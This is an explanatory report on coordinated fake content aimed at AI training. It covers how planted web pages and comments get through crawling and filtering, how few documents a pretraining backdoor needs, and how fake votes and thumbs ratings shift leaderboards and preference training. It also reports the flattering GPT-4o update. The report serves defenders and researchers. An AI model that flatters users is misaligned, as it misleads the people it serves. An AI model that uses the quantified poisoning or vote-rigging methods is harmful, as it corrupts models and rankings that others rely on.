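# Coordinated fake content as a threat to AI training data and human feedback

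## What is attacked and how detection is measured

Coordinated fake content is text, ratings or votes that look like the work of many independent people or websites but come from one operator. Sellers buy it to promote their products on review sites, and political actors use it to make an opinion look popular. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made fake text almost free to produce. They are also a new target, because developers build them from material that strangers supply. A model first learns from a pretraining corpus, a huge body of mostly web text. Developers then adjust and rank it using preference signals, which are judgements that one answer is better than another, or that an answer is good or bad. Anyone can publish a web page, and on some services anyone can vote, so an operator with enough sites or accounts can try to bias either the corpus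 or the preference signals.

### From web page to training text

Many pretraining corpora begin with Common Crawl, a nonprofit that copies part of the web every month or so and gives the copies away. Its October 2026 archive holds 2.16 billion pages. According to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), that month's pages came from 33.1 million registered domains and included 0.7 billion addresses, roughly a third of the archive, that the crawler had never visited before.

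All developers process this material before training on it. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes each step of the pipeline at the Allen Institute for AI, which releases its training data along with its models. The team started with 104 crawls, up to the end of 2024, containing 252.6 billion documents. Software extracted the running text from the page markup. Simple rules then discarded pages from a blocklist of spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or internal repetition, and pages not in English. This filtering removed 84.6% of the documents and left 38.8 billion.

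The team then deleted exact copies, which made up 67% of the remaining documents, leaving 12.8 billion. Next, they used MinHash, which estimates how many short word sequences two texts share, to find near-copies, such as one article on several domains with different headers and footers. They kept only the most recently crawled document in each group, which reduced the total to 9.8 billion. Finally, they cut repeated passages of 500 bytes or more, which left 9.7 billion documents.

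Deduplication is the step that matters most for a campaign. Posting one article on a thousand sites gains almost nothing, since the pipeline keeps only one copy, but a thousand articles that make the same point in different words all get through. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which describes building a corpus at the Chinese company Meituan, found that a lot of repetition gets through even without an adversary. Template pages, such as salary calculators for one state after another, differed enough in wording to escape overlap matching, and single clusters contained hundreds of thousands of documents. The team therefore added a comparison by meaning, using embeddings (lists of numbers that lie close together when texts mean similar things). But in the band of highest similarity, the usual fixed threshold had a false-positive rate of 37.5%, and a softer voting rule only reduced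 it to 28%.

For the quality filtering that follows, the Olmo team trained a small classifier to separate good pages from ordinary web text. Its examples of good text included UltraChat and WildChat, two collections of chatbot conversations, so such a filter probably doesn't penalize a fluent page written by a language model and may favor it. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a pipeline, run on Common Crawl data up to October 2025, in which language models score every document on factual accuracy as well as coherence and grammar. This scoring may catch a blatant falsehood, but it is much less likely to catch a claim too obscure to have appeared in the scoring model's training data.

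In the last step, mixing, the Olmo team sorted its web pages into 24 topics and 20 quality tiers and decided how often to use each of the 480 bins. In their example, they drop the worst 40% of pages and use the best 5% seven times, so a planted page that scores well can appear in the training data several times. The final mix came to 5.93 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), about three quarters of them from general web pages.

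### From a click to a reward

Developers pay for much of their preference data. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an arrangement in which a vendor's annotators read two answers to the same prompt and mark which is better, often on a five-point scale that the developer later reduces to a win or loss. A small contract runs for about six weeks and costs around $500,000. An outsider has to get hired to interfere with this data, so fewer people can tamper with it than with the open web. Nobody outside these companies can tell how clean the data is, because as of 2026 no open model had come with all its human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it.

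Every user of a chatbot can click its thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and those clicks do reach training. The best evidence is an accident that OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes. On 25 April 2025 the company released an update of its GPT-4o model whose training had included an extra reward signal from these ratings. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. The company's early assessment was that several changes had combined to cause this and that user feedback had likely amplified it. The feedback came from ordinary users, not attackers. OpenAI did not publish the weight it gave to the ratings, so we can't tell from this episode how many fake clicks an attacker would need to influence a model.

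Public votes are the third source. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a visitor writes a prompt and the platform picks two models to answer it. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains that the answers appear side by side without names, and that the visitor sees the names only after choosing A, B, a tie or "both are bad". Arena's *FAQ* invites people to vote as often as they like. It also says the company shares conversation data with the firms whose models it ranks, so activity on the site may affect model development as well as the ranking. By 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) had collected 9,241,799 votes on 427 text models.

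### The formula behind both

Reward models and leaderboards turn comparisons into scores with the same equation, the Bradley-Terry model:

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_a − r_b)))

Here r_a and r_b are the scores of the two things being compared. Equal scores give each side a 50% chance. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring side about a 73% chance, and a lead of 2.3 gives it odds of ten to one. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change it.

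On a leaderboard each model has one score, and software searches for the set of scores that makes the recorded votes most probable. Arena's code for this is public as LMArena's *Arena-Rank*. Arena scales the scores for display so that a model with a 100-point lead should win 64% of votes (*RSI Arena*, 2026), and one with a 400-point lead has ten-to-one odds of winning (*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, 2026). On 22 November the top model led the second by seven points, which gives it an expected 51 wins in 100. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) points out that Arena's fit gives an old comparison the same weight as a new one.

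A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a score. Training adjusts the network to minimize −log P(chosen beats rejected) over all the comparisons, and the developer then trains the chatbot towards answers that the network scores highly. A fake vote on a leaderboard shifts a list of scores, whereas a fake vote in a reward model's training data shifts the network, and with it the scores of answers that nobody voted on.

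The formula also determines how strongly a single vote pulls on the gap between two scores. The pull equals one minus the probability the formula had assigned to that result. If the current scores give model A a 90% chance of winning, a vote for A has a pull of 0.1 and a vote for model B has a pull of 0.9. Surprising votes therefore count most, which helps an attacker promoting a model that is expected to lose. But honest votes also depart from the formula. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) examined 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as Bradley-Terry predicts. Correcting for this barely changed the order of the leaderboard, but a detector that treated every departure from the formula as fraud would flag many honest voters.

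### Campaigns, sybils, poisoning and backdoors

A campaign is one operator's set of fake items, together with the accounts or sites that publish them. The pro-Kremlin Pravda network of news sites is a well-known case. A sybil is one of many identities that a single person or organisation controls and presents as separate. For example, if one person posts reviews under ten names, each of those identities is a sybil.

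Data poisoning means placing items in training data to change what the trained model does. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, note that language models are trained in several stages, including pretraining, fine-tuning and preference alignment, and that each stage can be poisoned. The aim may be broad, such as making a model worse at everything, or narrow, such as making it repeat one claim. A backdoor is a trained-in behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. Ordinary testing tends to miss it because the model behaves normally the rest of the time.

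Poisoning requires intent, so the definition excludes fake content that was not aimed at a model. A seller who floods the web with fake praise for a mattress may care only about human shoppers, but if a crawler collects the pages, a model can still learn from them. The developer then has the same problem as with deliberate poisoning.

### Written by AI, false, or coordinated

AI-written, false and coordinated content are different things, though people often treat them as the same, and a detector for one is a poor detector for the others. A mechanic who asks a chatbot to tidy up an accurate repair guide for her own website has published AI-written text that is neither false nor coordinated. *Beyond Disinformation* (Malkamäki, Balinhas and colleagues, 2026), a survey that treats distorted content, inauthentic actors and coordinated processes separately, gives examples of the other two properties.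 A conspiracist who promotes pseudo-science under his own name spreads falsehood, and he can do it alone and without a chatbot. Bots that amplify sound public health information are coordinated, even though the information is true and a doctor may have written it.

The distinction is even clearer for votes, which contain no text for an AI-text detector to examine and no claims for a fact-checker to test. The survey's examples also include members of one online community voting en masse in another's poll, where coordination is the only detectable sign of an attack.

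A defender can look for a coordination signal, which is a measurable similarity between accounts or sites that independent actors would rarely show, such as shared timing, targets, links or meaning. But Malkamäki and colleagues warn that coordination can also arise spontaneously, as when thousands of people react to the same divisive news within an hour. They also treat secrecy as a separate question, since an openly partisan campaign that discloses who runs it misleads nobody about its origin.

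### Why a good detector can be mostly wrong

Precision is the share of flagged items that are fake, and recall is the share of fake items that the detector flags. A detector that flags everything has perfect recall but poor precision, so either number alone is a weak measure of a detector. A third measure, AUC, is the chance that the detector scores a random fake item above a random real one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1.0.

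Suppose 1,000 of one million pages are fake, and a detector catches 90% of the fakes and falsely flags 1% of the real pages.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fake pages | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Real pages | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| All pages | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

The precision is 900 out of 10,890, or about 8%, so about eleven of every twelve flagged pages are real. On a test set with 1,000 fake and 1,000 real pages, a common design in research, the same detector flags 900 fakes and 10 real pages, for a precision of 99%. Recall is 90% in both settings, and the AUC is also the same (at least 0.89, whatever the rest of the detector's ROC curve looks like), because neither measure depends on how common fakes are. Precision does depend on it, so precision on a balanced test set is a very poor guide to precision on the open web.

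The harm from false alarms depends on what happens to the flagged items. A pretraining team can lose 9,990 real pages in a million without much harm, since pipelines already discard many more than that; the Olmo pipeline kept fewer than 4% of its documents. The risk is that the losses are concentrated in one kind of page. Li and colleagues found that standard filtering rules removed mathematical and technical writing in particular, because a rule that counts letters can't separate formulas from garbled text. When the flagged items are votes or accounts, each false alarm excludes a real person.

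A second, independent signal can greatly improve precision. If another test also catches 90% of fakes with a 1% false-alarm rate, and the defender flags only pages that fail both tests, the flagged pages are about 810 fakes and 100 real pages, a precision of 89%. This is the optimistic case, because real signals are seldom fully independent. An adaptive attacker, one who knows which signals the detector uses and changes behaviour to avoid them, can also lower the 90% detection rate.

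Review platforms have fought paid fakes for two decades, and they can check a review's wording, who wrote it, when, and what else that account reviewed. A pretraining team typically sees text, a web address and a crawl date, plus the links between sites if it consults Common Crawl's separate web graph, which covered 235 million hosts for the summer of 2026. Arena can see votes as they arrive, but the data it releases include a timestamp and no voter identity, as *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* notes. Which of the review platforms' signals exist in training data, and which of those still separate fake from real when an operator can buy a thousand different, fluent texts for almost nothing?

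## How fake web pages reach a pretraining corpus and change a model

A fake page can change a model only if a crawler finds the page and the text is in the file that the web server sends. The text must then get through the developer's filters, and the model has to learn something from it that later training doesn't undo. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit of Common Crawl by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), compares several state-linked campaigns that failed at different steps in this process.

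### Getting into the archive

The pro-Kremlin Pravda network has used AI tools to publish millions of articles. Common Crawl held only 37 articles from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Crawlers can find the site's pages easily because its robots.txt file, which lists what crawlers may visit, links to a sitemap, a directory of the site's pages. DFRLab thinks Common Crawl's software probably also began to treat the domain as more valuable in late 2024. Even so, the site added pages much faster than the crawler collected them.

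Forty thousand pages is a tiny share of the roughly two billion in one monthly crawl, and at the Olmo pipeline's average survival rate, only about 1,500 of them would reach a model. The true number could be higher, since clean English news copy probably does well on quality rules. But *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) describes the Pravda sites as aggregators that mass-translate existing pro-Kremlin material, so the number could also be lower, because deduplication is good at removing reposts.

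Common Crawl had indexed many sites run by Glassbridge, a network of Chinese PR firms that pass off state media as independent news, but the archived pages that DFRLab spot-checked contained no article text. The sites load their articles with JavaScript, code that runs in the reader's browser, and Common Crawl saves the raw page without running any code. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) ruled out automatically placed web ads as a way to get text into training data for much the same reason, since the saved page contains the ad slot but not the ad. This protection is accidental, and an operator can switch in an afternoon to a template that works without JavaScript. Some other crawlers also run JavaScript.

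### Getting past the filters

Graf and colleagues also estimated the odds for an operator who owns no websites at all and instead posts comments under other people's articles. They multiplied three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(extraction keeps the comment) × P(filters keep the page)

Researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 crawl and found comment systems on 3.4% of them. To avoid tampering with live sites, they replaced real comments in the saved copies with their own short texts, then ran the usual extraction and filtering software. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Of the pages that remained, the rule-based filters from the Olmo 3 pipeline kept 28.8%, the English-language filters kept 40.4% of those, and the quality classifier kept 47.1% of what was left, so 5.5% passed all three stages. Multiplying this by the extraction rate and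 the share of pages with comment systems gives 0.13% of all scanned pages.

Posting comments takes little effort, so an operator can make up for the low success rate by trying many pages. To get 250 comments into the finished corpus, an operator would have to try about 190,000 random pages, of which roughly 6,500 would have a comment section. This estimate probably overstates the attacker's success somewhat, because saved pages don't show a site's server-side spam protection. The result would also differ with another developer's filters.

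The filters do badly at catching planted comments because they evaluate whole pages, so a comment benefits from the quality of the article above it. Deduplicating whole documents made no difference, since each comment was on a different page. The Olmo team's last cleaning step removes repeated passages only if they are at least 500 bytes long, and the planted comments averaged 37.5 words, about half that length.

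Earlier attacks relied on narrower weaknesses. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues pointed out that some datasets were only lists of web addresses, and each developer had to download the content separately. When a domain on the list expired, anyone could buy it and serve new content to every later downloader. They also studied Wikipedia, which dataset builders copy at regular intervals. An edit made just before the copy stays in the dataset even if volunteers revert it minutes later. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports their estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens.

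Both weaknesses have simple remedies. If the list includes a cryptographic fingerprint of each page, a downloader can detect changed content, and if the copying happens at unpredictable times, a vandal can't time an edit to match it. Neither remedy helps against a page that was fake from the day it went up. Wikipedia is also a small target now. Graf and colleagues note that it supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus used to train Olmo 3.

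The largest documented case of coordinated text in a training set involves Chinese state media rather than trickery of this kind. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset derived from Common Crawl, with articles that China's Publicity Department had scripted for newspapers and articles from a state-approved news app. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, shared long stretches of wording with these articles, roughly 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention certain political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news domain, so a blocklist of state outlets would miss most of the copies.

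### What a model can recite

A page in the corpus may still leave no trace in the model. To look for traces, DFRLab used Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model that has not been trained to behave like a chat assistant. The researchers entered the opening sentence of an article and checked whether the model continued with the rest.

The model reproduced, almost word for word, a January 2023 article by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, that repeated a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times that year. The model also completed a press release about a Chinese state documentary. Glassbridge-linked sites had carried the release, but it had also gone out on PR Newswire, and the model may have learned it there. The researchers could not get the model to reproduce any text from Reliable Russian News, a site run by Russia's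 long-running Doppelgänger operation, despite nearly 10,000 archived pages.

DFRLab attributes the RT result to heavy archiving, which is plausible but unproven. Meta deduplicates its data, so 17 captures of one address may have counted as one document, and other sites may have reposted the story. The negative result for Doppelgänger is even weaker evidence. DFRLab takes it as a sign that archived pages don't always end up in a model. That is surely true, but a model can learn a claim from a hundred articles without being able to recite any of them. A recitation test detects text that appeared many times in the same words in the training data, so it is very unlikely to detect a campaign that words every article differently.

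The audit also can't answer the question in its title, because Llama 3.1's training data ends in December 2023 and the Pravda network published most of its material later. DFRLab acknowledges this and adds that the model is about two generations behind the frontier. DFRLab chose it because few large base models are public. So there is good evidence that Pravda pages are in the archive, but this audit doesn't yet provide any that a model has learned from them.

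For commercial models, the best evidence of this type again concerns Chinese state media. Waight and colleagues took 20-word phrases distinctive of the state-coordinated articles and gave the first ten words of each to several commercial models. The models produced the exact continuation for between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, and did so no more often for common phrases from the Chinese web.

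### How many documents a backdoor needs

Until late 2025, researchers usually measured poisoning attacks by their share of the training data. In 2024 Yiming Zhang and colleagues pretrained models of up to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on data that was 0.1% poison. Some of the planted behaviours persisted through the later stages of training, including one that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger. But if an attack had to supply 0.1% of the data, large models would be hard to attack, because 0.1% of their training data is a lot of text.

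Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested whether the share of poisoned documents is the right measure. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on between 6 billion and 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens. They repeated every combination three times, training 72 models in total.

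The researchers measured the attack's success by perplexity, which is low when text is predictable and very high when it is gibberish. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant visibly broken text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 in models of every size, and the models wrote normally when the trigger was absent. With 100 documents, the attack failed. Each model was trained on the standard 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest was trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but the extra data did not protect it.

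The table compares the two ways of counting, using the paper's average of 1,680 tokens per poisoned document. The last row applies the arithmetic to the Olmo 3 training mix, which is far outside the range Souly and colleagues tested.

| Training set | Documents needed for a 0.1% share | Share that 250 documents make up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 billion tokens (600M model) | about 7,100 | 0.0035% |
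| 260 billion tokens (13B model) | about 155,000 | 0.00016% |
| 5.93 trillion tokens (Olmo 3 mix) | about 3.5 million | 0.000007% |

As training datasets grow, an attacker who needs a fixed share of the data must plant more documents, while one who needs a fixed number has more places to plant the same number. A filter that removes 90% of a campaign's pages would work very well against an attacker who needs a share, but an attacker who needs 250 documents can publish 2,500 so that about 250 remain.

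Souly and colleagues suggest that dilution matters so little because larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the extra clean data. It probably also helps the attack that the trigger doesn't occur in clean text, so the model doesn't learn a different response to it from the other 260 billion tokens.

To see what else might matter, the team resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from its halfway point. They planted a different backdoor, which switched the model's output from English to German. They varied how many poisoned documents went into each batch (the group of texts a model processes before each adjustment) and how often a poisoned batch came up. The total number of poisoned documents again explained most of the result. Packing many into one batch made each less effective, perhaps because learning the behaviour takes a certain number of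 separate adjustments. The number of poisoned examples also mattered most when the team poisoned the fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, even as they raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

Further training on clean text weakened the Pythia backdoor. It had worked almost every time, but its success rate fell slowly over at least 1,700 additional steps, faster for some ways of mixing in the poison than for others. The team had only three such cases and drew no general rule from them. They did not test whether the backdoors in their pretrained models would survive the training that turns a base model into an assistant.

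DFRLab overstates the findings of this work when it writes that 250 documents can "compromise the answers of even very large" models and that a full retrain is the only fix. In the experiments, the models produced gibberish after a trigger, but their ordinary answers were left intact. The largest model was about a thirtieth of the size of the one in DFRLab's own audit. When the team tried clean training on a backdoor, it reduced the backdoor's effect.

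More harmful behaviour also seems to require more poisoned documents. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that survived clean post-training and grew stronger as model size increased from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. With only 2,500 poisoned documents, however, it worked on 1.4% of test prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. The figure of 250 documents is therefore best read as the number needed for one very simple backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters.

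### Changing what a model says about a topic

Most of the campaigns in DFRLab's audit aim instead for a model that repeats their version of events to anyone who asks. This is probably harder than planting a backdoor. Ordinary pages don't contain a backdoor's trigger, but a great many of them cover the war in Ukraine, and training on those affects the same predictions that the fake pages are meant to change. The campaign's share of everything the corpus contains on that subject may therefore matter again. A subject with hardly any other coverage would be closer to the trigger case.

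Graf and colleagues tested a mild version of this with brand preferences. They wrote short texts that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and mixed them into the pretraining data of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a new sentence praising the favoured brand than to the same sentence with the names swapped. The 1.3-billion-parameter model did so 52.5% of the time when trained without the added texts, 63.7% when they made up 0.001% of tokens, and 71.5% when they made up 0.1%.

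Most of the effect disappeared after instruction tuning, which trains a model on example conversations so that it follows requests. The 1.3-billion-parameter model was then 2.3 points above its baseline at the lowest dose and 2.6 points above at a dose a hundred times higher. The smallest model kept about 40% of the shift at the highest dose, so larger models seem safer here, the opposite of what Hu and colleagues found for their backdoor. Texts without question-and-answer labels, which look most like natural comments, had no measurable effect on the tuned 1.3-billion-parameter model.

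The lowest dose for the 1.3-billion-parameter model is about 520,000 tokens, a little more than the 420,000 in the 250 documents Souly and colleagues used for their backdoor. Roughly the same amount of text reliably breaks a model's output after a trigger, but moves a brand preference by 11 points before tuning and 2 points after it.

Other researchers have implanted false facts by giving an existing model further training on documents that assert them. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), they trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on documents about 40 false facts. The model treated the facts as true 8% of the time with one document per fact, 28% with 100, and 32% with 500. A campaign could therefore get most of the effect of 500 varied articles with 100, but even with 500 the model would usually not treat the false claim as true.

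*Believe It or Not* (2025) found little sign that models discount claims from unknown sources, as defenders would want. In the study, a language model rewrote synthetic documents that implanted a false fact. One version named well-known institutions, another named invented ones, and a third removed every mark of credibility. The model being trained learned the fact about equally well from each version. It learned the fact somewhat less well when everyday words replaced technical language.

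The strongest result on a contested subject comes from Waight and colleagues. They continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, a 2023 model, on state-scripted Chinese news articles, then gave it standard post-training in English. They then asked it 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders and institutions. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more pro-government answer than the original in nearly 80% of comparisons. Unscripted state-controlled articles on similar events had a smaller effect, and random Chinese web pages had the smallest. The slant therefore doesn't come from the language alone. The effect was weaker in languages that share few characters with Chinese.

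The political slant survived post-training while the preference between aircraft makers mostly did not, but the experiments differed in several ways that favoured the Chinese articles. Llama 2 had seen little Chinese text, so it had little earlier material to offset the new articles. The articles also came at the end of pretraining instead of being scattered through it, and the post-training was in another language. These differences suggest that small languages and thinly covered subjects are the most exposed. The experiments don't show what a few thousand English pages about a heavily reported war would do, and none of these teams planted such pages in the full pretraining run of a large model and tested the finished chatbot.

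### Learned or looked up

Many chatbots search the web while they answer, so a false claim in an answer may come from the training data or from a page the chatbot just found. The operator of a search tool can block a bad site right away, but a claim that a model has learned stays until further training changes it.

People often confuse pretraining on a fake page with finding it through search. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a journalist who published a page about an invented hot-dog-eating championship, with himself as the winner. Leading chatbots repeated it in less than 24 hours. Despite the post's title, the chatbots almost certainly found the page by searching, because 24 hours is far too short for pretraining.

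The same confusion appears in the dispute over "LLM grooming", the idea that Russia floods the web to shape what chatbots say. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots had repeated false claims from the Pravda network in 33% of their answers. Alyukov and colleagues objected that NewsGuard had not published its full set of prompts or coding rules, that it had used obscure prompts designed to get around safety filters, and that it had counted answers that mentioned a claim only to flag it as disinformation.

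They then ran their own audit on 22 April 2025, putting 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, four times each from Manchester and from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers cited Pravda to support a false claim. Most of the others that cited it included some kind of caution, though about a third presented the Pravda story as one side of "conflicting reports".

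Their explanation is the data void, a subject on which reliable sources have published almost nothing, so a search returns whatever is there. They argue that if grooming had worked, Pravda links would have appeared for many kinds of questions. Instead, all 34 links came from narrow questions: 14 from the five they took from NewsGuard, and 20 from five they modelled on individual Pravda stories. Three broad questions about well-known falsehoods produced no Pravda links.

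The audit is good evidence that ordinary users rarely met this material in spring 2025, but weaker evidence against grooming. A campaign that floods the web would succeed first on subjects that nobody else covers, so links to Pravda sites on narrow questions are consistent with both grooming and a simple lack of other sources. Alyukov and colleagues reply that the Pravda sites translate everything and don't aim at gaps, but the operator's intentions don't change the chatbot's answer. In the audit, Gemini gave about two thirds of the answers that supported false claims, yet it never cited a Pravda site. Those answers could come from other websites, training data or plain error, and the audit can't show which.

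By DFRLab's count, Common Crawl held just 37 pages from the English Pravda site in November 2024, so the chatbots of the following spring can't have learned much from that archive. Developers also run their own crawlers, so this isn't conclusive, but live search is the more likely source of nearly all the Pravda links on both sides of the dispute. If so, NewsGuard's 33% and the audit's 5% mostly measure search. The 40,000 pages that entered Common Crawl over the following year could affect later models. Asking those models the same questions with search switched off would test this.

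### Open campaigns against AI crawlers

Since 2025, some people have publicly recruited others for data poisoning. Futurism reported in January 2026 on Poison Fountain, a project that asks website owners to hide links to corrupted data in their pages for AI crawlers to follow. A Reddit poisoning community had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Its best-known success, a false AI search summary on DuckDuckGo that Donald Trump had died of rabies, again looks like a case of live retrieval. Other tools are closer to self-defence. TechSpot's *This free font can trick AI scrapers into swallowing gibberish* (2026) describes a typeface, made by a Brazilian studio and a Danish type foundry, that turns a site's text into gibberish for scrapers.

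Unlike the Pravda network, these efforts rely on the participation of real websites that may have good reputations, so a defender can't dismiss them as a fake network. The corrupted text may still reveal the campaign if it comes from one supplier and appears on otherwise unrelated sites.

Plausible false claims are a greater danger than crude gibberish, which is unlikely to get past quality filters. Graf and colleagues also tested having a language model rewrite web pages before training, as some developers do. The rewriting removed the signal from gibberish-style poison but preserved about two thirds of planted false claims.

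Someone who wants to make a model worse at everything also faces different arithmetic from someone planting a backdoor. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained small Olmo-style models with varying shares of corrupted data and compared each with a clean twin. The damage roughly followed a power law:

Δ ≈ C · ε^a

Here ε is the poisoned share of the data, Δ is the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, and C and a are constants fitted to the runs. They proved that if the training objective changes smoothly as poison is added, a should generally equal 2, so halving the poisoned share would cut Δ to a quarter. In their runs, however, a was fractional and varied with model size and training time.

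Their proposed explanation is that much of what a model learns comes from rare, extreme examples. A learner that limits the influence of these examples loses some real information, but one that doesn't is more exposed to the poison. In a simplified model they could solve exactly, the best compromise yields an exponent of q/(q+2) or 2 − 2/q, depending on how much data there is for each thing to be learned. A higher q means that extreme examples are rarer. The first exponent is always below 1, and when it applies, a small share of poison does more damage than its size suggests. But the damage still depends on the share, so a campaign to spoil models in general has to grow with their training data.

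## How fake ratings and votes change a model or a leaderboard

Suppose 1,000 honest people compare two answers and prefer answer a to answer b by 900 votes to 100. The Bradley-Terry model then puts answer a ahead by ln 9, or 2.20, which means answer a has a 90% chance of winning the next vote. If an operator adds 300 fake votes for answer b, the count becomes 900 to 400 and the lead falls to ln 2.25, or 0.81. The fake votes are 23% of the total but remove 63% of the lead. On Arena's scale, the lead drops from 382 points to 141.

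### Why a vote against the consensus pulls hardest

The fitting software looks for the gap d that makes the recorded votes most probable. With n_a votes for a and n_b votes for b, the logarithm of that probability is

n_a · log σ(d) + n_b · log σ(−d), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

and its slope is

n_a · (1 − σ(d)) − n_b · σ(d)

The best fit is the gap d at which the slope is zero, so σ(d) = n_a / (n_a + n_b) and d = ln(n_a / n_b). The slope is the sum of the pulls from single votes described earlier. With 900 votes for a and 100 for b, each vote for a pushes the gap up by 0.1 and each vote for b pushes it down by 0.9. One fake vote for b therefore cancels nine honest votes for a, and it would take 2,700 more votes for a to undo 300 fake votes for b.

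| What the operator does | Votes for a | Votes for b | Fitted gap | Chance that a wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 900 | 100 | 2.20 | 90% |
| Adds 300 votes for a | 1,200 | 100 | 2.48 | 92% |
| Adds 300 votes for b | 900 | 400 | 0.81 | 69% |
| Changes 300 votes from a to b | 600 | 400 | 0.41 | 60% |

The effect of a fake vote also depends on how many honest votes agree with it. The first fake vote for b moves the gap by about 1/n_b, which is 0.01 here. Each later one moves it less, and the 300th moves it by 0.0025. If the honest voters had split 500 to 500, the first fake vote would have moved the gap by only 0.002. If only ten people had compared the answers and split 9 to 1, three fake votes would have moved the gap as much as the 300 did.

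A reward model's training data usually contains many different pairs of answers with very few votes on each, and the model in effect pools the votes on similar answers. An attacker can therefore spread fake votes over many pairs. These votes have less influence where honest people have rated similar answers.

### A user with only prompts and thumbs

The GPT-4o episode showed that ratings from ordinary users are used in training. But the model's flattery was a broad tendency that a great many users rewarded at once. An attacker usually wants something specific, such as making the model repeat one false claim, and has far fewer ratings to give.

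Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, simulated an attacker of this kind. The attacker can choose a prompt and click thumbs up or down, but the model writes the answer, so a false claim can enter the data only if the model produces it. The researchers used prompts that led the model to give either a true or a false statement, roughly at random, and then rewarded the false one. An even split helps the attacker because a false answer the model never gives can't be rewarded, and rewarding one it always gives changes it little, since surprising votes count most. GPT-5 produced the false statement 43% of the time with these prompts, so newer models also comply, though the researchers did not train GPT-5 on the results.

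The researchers trained Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model, on 2,000 rated answers. The simulated attacker supplied 10% of them, and the rest came from a public preference dataset. Most runs used KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), which trains on single answers marked good or bad. Others used DPO (Direct Preference Optimization), which trains on pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model.

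| Aim of the attack | Multiple-choice questions | Open-ended questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belief in an invented animal (KTO) | from 5% to between 51% and 65% | mostly failed |
| False financial news (KTO) | from 34% to 81% | mostly failed |
| Insecure code (KTO) | rose to 53% | 60% of solutions |
| Belief in an invented animal (DPO) | 11% | 5% |

The questions had two options, so random guessing would select the invented animal half the time. The simpler version of the attack, which raised the rate from 5% to 51%, therefore took the model from almost always answering correctly to answering at about chance. The version in which the attacker's prompt also contained the target question reached 65%, only modestly above chance.

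The attack worked poorly on open-ended questions, which are closer to normal use. Even with up to 2,000 poisoned examples in a training set of 5,000, the model went back to its earlier answers about the invented animal and the financial news. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, it gave the planted answer 16% of the time, but an attacker on a large service is unlikely to supply half of all ratings.

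The training method can implant false facts. When the researchers put the false answers directly into the data as replies to plain questions, which an ordinary user can't do, the model repeated them in 93% of open-ended answers. The contrived prompt seems to limit what an ordinary user can do. The model learns to prefer the false statement when someone has just offered it as an option, but this preference carries over only weakly to conversations where nobody has mentioned the statement.

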